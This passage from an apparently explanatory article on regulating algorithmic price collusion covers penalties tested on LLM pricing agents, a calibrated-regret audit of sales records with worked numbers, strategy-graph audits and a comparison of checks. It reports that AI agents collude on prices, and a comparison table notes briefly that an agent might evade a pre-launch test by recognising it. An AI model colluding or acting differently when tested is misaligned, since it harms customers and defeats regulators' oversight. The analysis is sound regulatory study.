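With triple damages and a one-in-five chance of paying them, the most profitable shared price falls from 1.925 to about 1.77. A fixed fine with the same chance of being imposed costs the same at either price, so firms that still find collusion worthwhile have no reason to lower their price. If the chance of paying triple damages rises to one in three, expected damages equal the whole overcharge. A firm then keeps only the competitive margin on each sale, and raising the shared price only loses customers.

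In the experiment with DeepSeek agents, the warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Expected damages brought prices under the profit prompt close to that level and removed the statistically significant difference between the two prompts. The entrant had the strongest effect, lowering prices under both prompts below the competitive level for a market that includes the entrant.

This comparison is more useful than the simulated prices because an error in the demand formula may not change how the rules rank. All the experiments together cost about $100 in model fees, and a legislature could not test three antitrust regimes on real shoppers.

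The ranking still depends on how practical each rule is. In the simulation, the researchers could calculate damages from the exact competitive price, which a court would have to estimate. Tacit collusion is also mostly legal, so there would be no damages to pay unless the law changed. Bringing a new competitor into the market would be harder for an authority than ordering a firm to pay. Prices below the competitive level may not last, since they reduce profits for the agents' owners.

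Other experiments with similar rules gave different results. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, a "warden" model imposed fines of a few per cent of profits, which had little effect on collusion and with some prompts did not help at all. *Institutional AI* found a larger improvement from penalties in a market where firms chose quantities, though profits there also stayed above the competitive level. The size of the fines, the way the warden set them and the market all differed, so these results do not show that penalties fail in general.

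How well a warning works also depends on the model. It was the weakest of the three measures with DeepSeek-V3.1, but a plain instruction to avoid collusion was enough for GPT-5.4, so damages could hardly have improved on the warning for that model. Before relying on the ranking, a lawmaker would need to repeat the comparison with the models that firms use.

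## Checking pricing algorithms after launch

An authority can also judge a pricing algorithm by its record in the real market instead of forecasting its behavior. The authority still has to tell competition from collusion, because a high price may simply reflect high costs or strong demand.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit for pricing algorithms already in use. The auditor calculates how much more a firm could have earned by consistently replacing each of its prices with a better one, while its rivals' prices stayed the same. This missed profit is called calibrated regret, or swap regret. A competing firm should have almost none, because it already charges close to the most profitable price given its rivals' prices. If a firm instead keeps its price high for fear of retaliation, its regret is large, because undercutting its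 rivals would have raised its profit at the time. The auditor can therefore detect such a firm even if no price war breaks out.

### The audit step by step

In each period, the firm's algorithm assigns a probability to each price on its list and draws one at random. The firm records the probabilities, the price drawn and the share of potential customers who bought. It does not have to hand over its source code or its rivals' prices.

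The 2024 version works only if every price always has some chance of being drawn. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop that requirement. Their audit has four steps:

1. Estimate sales at every price in every period. For the price drawn, divide actual sales by that price's probability. For other prices that could have been drawn, enter zero. For a price with no chance of being drawn, use the estimate for the nearest lower price that had one. If there is none, assume that every customer would have bought.
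2. Calculate the regret for each cost the firm might plausibly have.
3. Keep the cost that gives the lowest regret.
4. Add a margin for statistical error. The firm passes if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the regret the authority tolerates.

For a firm with unit cost $c$, the regret over $T$ periods is

$$R(c)=\sum_{p}\max_{p'}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t(p)\Big[(p'-c)\,x_t(p')-(p-c)\,x_t(p)\Big]$$

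where $w_t(p)$ is the probability of charging $p$ in period $t$ and $x_t(p)$ is the share of customers who would buy at that price. For each price $p$, the auditor looks for the replacement $p'$ that would have added most profit, then sums these gains.

### An example with two prices

Suppose a firm in the worked example can charge 1.60 or 1.70, its cost is 1, and its rival always charges 1.70. The firm randomly charges 1.70 with probability 0.9 and 1.60 with probability 0.1. In ten typical periods, it charges 1.60 once and sells 53.4 units per 100 potential customers in that period. Dividing those sales by 0.1 gives 534. The other nine periods count as zero, so the average over all ten periods, which is the estimate of sales at 1.60, is 53.4. The same calculation for 1.70 gives 43.5.

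A plain average would give the same answer here, but it would exaggerate how well 1.60 sells if the firm charged that price mainly on busy days. Dividing by the probabilities corrects for this.

The firm earns 30.42 per 100 customers at a price of 1.70 and would have earned 32.05 at 1.60. Since it charges 1.70 in 90% of periods, replacing that price with 1.60 would have added 0.9 × 1.63, or about 1.47 per period. Replacing 1.60 with 1.70 would have lost money, so the regret is 1.47.

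If the firm never charged 1.60, the auditor would assume that all 100 customers would have bought at that price, for a profit of 60. The regret would be almost 30 and the firm would fail. A firm that never changed its price would fail for the same reason, even if that price was perfectly competitive. The 2025 version therefore lets a firm skip some prices, such as 3.00 if it prefers 2.99. The firm still has to experiment, so colluding firms cannot pass the audit by holding their prices constant.

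### How much data the audit needs

Both versions give the same formula for a sufficient number of periods:

$$T\;\ge\;2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\eta}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{w}+1\right)^{2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $w$ the smallest probability the firm gives any price it might charge, and $\eta$ the accepted chance of a wrong result.

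In the example, the regret is 0.0147 per customer. To be sure of failing the firm, the authority has to set $r$ at half of that. With $\eta$ at 5 per cent, the formula gives about 264 million periods. That would take about 7,500 years for a firm that set one price every 15 minutes, or about nine months for an online shop that drew a new price for each of a million daily visitors. These figures are too low, because the proof requires an error margin half as wide as the formula delivers, which would take four times as many periods.

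The formula describes the worst case, and the estimates can be useful much sooner. Hartline and colleagues tested the 2025 audit on Q-learners with 19 possible prices over a million periods and obtained estimates precise enough to compare different costs. But they compared the estimates directly with the threshold, without adding the official margin. By my calculation, that margin would have been about 150, although regret in that experiment cannot reach 1. Since the margin counts against the firm, every firm would have failed, so a practical audit needs a much tighter one.

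More experimentation reduces the data the audit needs, but it costs the firm money. Lowering the smallest probability from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the audit take almost four times as long.

### Why low regret counts as competition

If all firms have almost no calibrated regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, prices may move together, for instance because all hotels know that demand is higher on weekdays, but no firm could gain by consistently replacing one of its prices with another.

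*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that in the logit market of the worked example, two identical sellers with vanishing calibrated regret almost always end up within two price steps of the competitive price. On the price list of the 2020 experiment, that means no higher than about 1.55. In the proof, the sellers first learn to avoid any price that earns less than some other price whatever the rival does. Once both avoid those prices, more prices become worse than an alternative and are ruled out in the same way, until only those near the competitive price are left.

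Q-learners escape this result because they count future profits.

A weaker standard, external regret, compares the firm's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Nisan and Zerah show that sellers can meet this standard at arbitrarily high prices if customers have no outside option. Hartline and colleagues give a simpler example. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller can recognise customers who value both products at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. The first seller has no external regret because no single price would earn it more, but it has calibrated regret because it would earn more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60.

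The calibrated standard is stricter than current law. In 1988 Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. The audit would in effect require firms to do this, because it compares a firm's profit with what other prices would have earned if no competitor had reacted. Two petrol stations that keep their prices high by watching each other would fail the audit, although this is legal.

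### High prices that can still pass

A firm can pass the check while charging a high price if the authority believes its costs may be high. The table shows this for two identical firms in the worked example, each with a true cost of 1.

| Price both charge | Above the competitive price | Regret per 100 customers | Cost at which the price would be competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 9% | 0.52 | 1.14 |
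| 1.70 | 15% | 1.72 | 1.26 |
| 1.80 | 22% | 3.70 | 1.38 |
| 1.925 | 31% | 7.42 | 1.53 |

If the authority accepts any cost up to 1.30, firms that charge 1.70 will pass no matter how much data it collects. The table also shows that regret falls much faster than the overcharge. Because the data needed grow with the square of $1/r$, detecting a price of 1.60 takes about 200 times as much data as detecting the monopoly price.

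The problem with costs can arise without any deception. In the 2025 simulation, Q-learners given their true costs of 0.1 and 0.2 mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. An authority using a threshold of 0.006 would catch this seller only if it ruled out the higher cost. Hartline and colleagues therefore want the authority to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry. A firm can also pass if it ignores information that would have led it to charge less.

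Price leadership is harder to classify. In the earlier example, where firm A holds its price at 1.65 and firm B undercuts it, A has a regret of 1.9 and B has none, because only A could have earned more at a different price. An authority that audited only B would find nothing wrong, although both prices are high. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that if the first firm in a market uses an algorithm with low calibrated regret, the next firm has a strong incentive to become a price leader like A.

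Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch the leader. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) adds that this outcome is not collusion, because one of the two sellers still competes. The first reply matters more to customers, since prices would fall if the leader had to pass the audit. But the leader may have meant no harm. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) notes that a deliberate leader looks the same as a seller who charges too much out of ignorance, so both would fail the audit.

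### Mapping how the algorithms respond

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes an audit that requires the authority to be able to query a frozen copy of every firm's algorithm and record the price it would set in each possible situation. The audit needs no information about costs, demand or even the level of prices.

The auditor draws each situation as a point, with an arrow to the situation that would follow. The 2020 market has 225 such points. Every path eventually reaches an attractor, which is a price pair or cycle that repeats forever. Most points may lead straight to the attractor if the firms compete, but many paths first pass through a price war if the firms collude by punishing price cuts.

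Two measures capture this difference. Maximum betweenness is the largest number of starting points whose paths pass through any single point outside the attractor. Attractor in-degree is the number of points that lead directly into the attractor, averaged over the attractor's points if it is a cycle. In one competitive equilibrium of a market with three prices, all nine points lead directly to the competitive price. In a collusive one, only two points, one of which is the high price itself, lead directly to the high price, and the other seven pass through the price war first.

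The researchers compared both measures with the profit gain:

| Pricing policies | Number | Correlation of betweenness with profit gain | Correlation of in-degree with profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equilibria of the three-price market | 101 | +0.94 | −0.83 |
| Q-learners from the 2020 experiment, with six discount factors | 1,800 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Another form of Q-learning, with five prices | 600 | +0.66 | −0.41 |
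| Q-learners with their training partners or with strangers | 1,000 | +0.69 | −0.60 |

With a correlation of 0.67, the measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in profit gain. That is enough to choose which firms to investigate but not to convict one, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff that applies across markets.

The measures also fail to detect grim-trigger strategies, under which prices never recover after a cut. The high price is then outside the largest connected part of the graph, which is the only part the auditor examines, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the market is competitive. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method classes as competitive are of this kind. Q-learners rarely learn such strategies, but a programmer could write one.

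The method works only for algorithms that give one fixed answer in each situation, which often rules out language models and algorithms that keep learning. The number of queries also grows quickly, because if the two firms remember two periods instead of one, there are 50,625 situations instead of 225.

### Whether to ban information exchange

Some lawmakers would rather ban algorithms from exchanging information than audit the results. Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) that a blanket ban could prevent algorithms from learning to compete.

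Their argument starts from a learner facing changing conditions. Suppose it chooses among three actions for 100 periods:

| Action | Payoff in each of the first 50 periods | Payoff in each of the last 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

No single action earns more than zero overall. A learner with no calibrated regret must play A in the first half. It can keep playing A for at most 25 periods of the second half, because after that it would have done better if it had played C every time it played A. It must then switch to B, and it ends with at least 25. It can beat every fixed action only because it responds to the change in conditions.

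Market conditions include the behaviour of other algorithms. The researchers prove that, for a broad class of gradual learners, there are games in which a learner without calibrated regret must pick up valuable information from the other player's behaviour. A rule against picking up any such information would therefore also prevent algorithms from learning to respond well to competitors.

The proof relies on specially constructed games, which the paper acknowledges may not be typical. In the logit duopoly, where such learners end up close to one competitive price, their prices would reveal little. The paper also lists the California and New York laws as complete bans on algorithms, but neither law prevents a firm from running its own agent.

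The argument is stronger against a rule requiring algorithms to be fully independent. Hartline and colleagues prefer to judge algorithms by their results. They favor statistical tests on data from deployed algorithms, with legal protection for those that pass. They also want closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of software that pools competitors' sensitive data.

### Audits and tests before launch compared

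| | Simulated test | Strategy-graph audit | Audit of sales records |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a result is possible | Before launch | Once the authority can query every firm's algorithm | After enough sales, which may take years |
| Harm before the result | None | Depends on how soon the firms give access | Customers may overpay throughout |
| What the tester needs | The agent, realistic rivals and a model of demand | Every algorithm's response in every situation | Price probabilities, prices, sales and a range for costs |
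| How a firm might evade it | An agent that recognises the test | Submitting a different algorithm from the one in use | Overstating costs or falsifying records |
| Main cost | Building a realistic market | Number of queries | Price experiments on real customers |

Which check is practical depends largely on the speed of the market. For a petrol station that changes its price ten times a day, an audit of sales records would probably come too late. A simulated test or a map of its algorithm's responses would be more useful, despite the limits of testing before launch. On a large online marketplace, sales records accumulate quickly, so an audit could be repeated.

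An audit also covers only a firm's past conduct. Hartline and colleagues consider a firm that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm. If the coin selects the competitive one, the firm passes the audit, and the researchers prove that no auditor could tell from the sales records alone that the firm might have used the collusive one. Passing therefore does not guarantee that the firm's prices will be competitive next year.

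### Scoring earlier forecasts with audit records

The records kept for an audit could also show how accurate a simulated test was. Before launch, the tester would record the forecast price and the demand formula, rivals and agent version used in the simulation. After launch, the firm's random price draws would show how real customers respond to different prices, which the tester had been unable to measure.

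Suppose the test predicted a price of 1.60, but the agent charges 1.70 after launch. The tester could rerun the simulation with the measured demand. If the new prediction is 1.68, the wrong demand formula accounts for 0.08 of the 0.10 error. The remaining 0.02 must come from something else, such as unrealistic rivals or an agent that behaved differently in the test. Replacing the simulated rivals with ones fitted to the real rivals' price records would help separate these causes.

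To score a forecast of the overcharge, the tester would need the competitive price as well as the regret from the audit. That price depends on every firm's costs and on how each firm's sales respond to the others' prices, so the tester would need records from all the sellers.

With many such comparisons, authorities could start to measure the error rates of a pre-deployment test. If only algorithms that pass are launched, though, audits can find collusive algorithms that the test missed but not competitive ones that it wrongly blocked. In the earlier example where 5 per cent of algorithms were collusive, audits of the 860 that passed might find the 5 collusive ones, but the 95 competitive ones that failed would never reach the market. To count those, an authority would have to let some failed algorithms run in a small, supervised trial.
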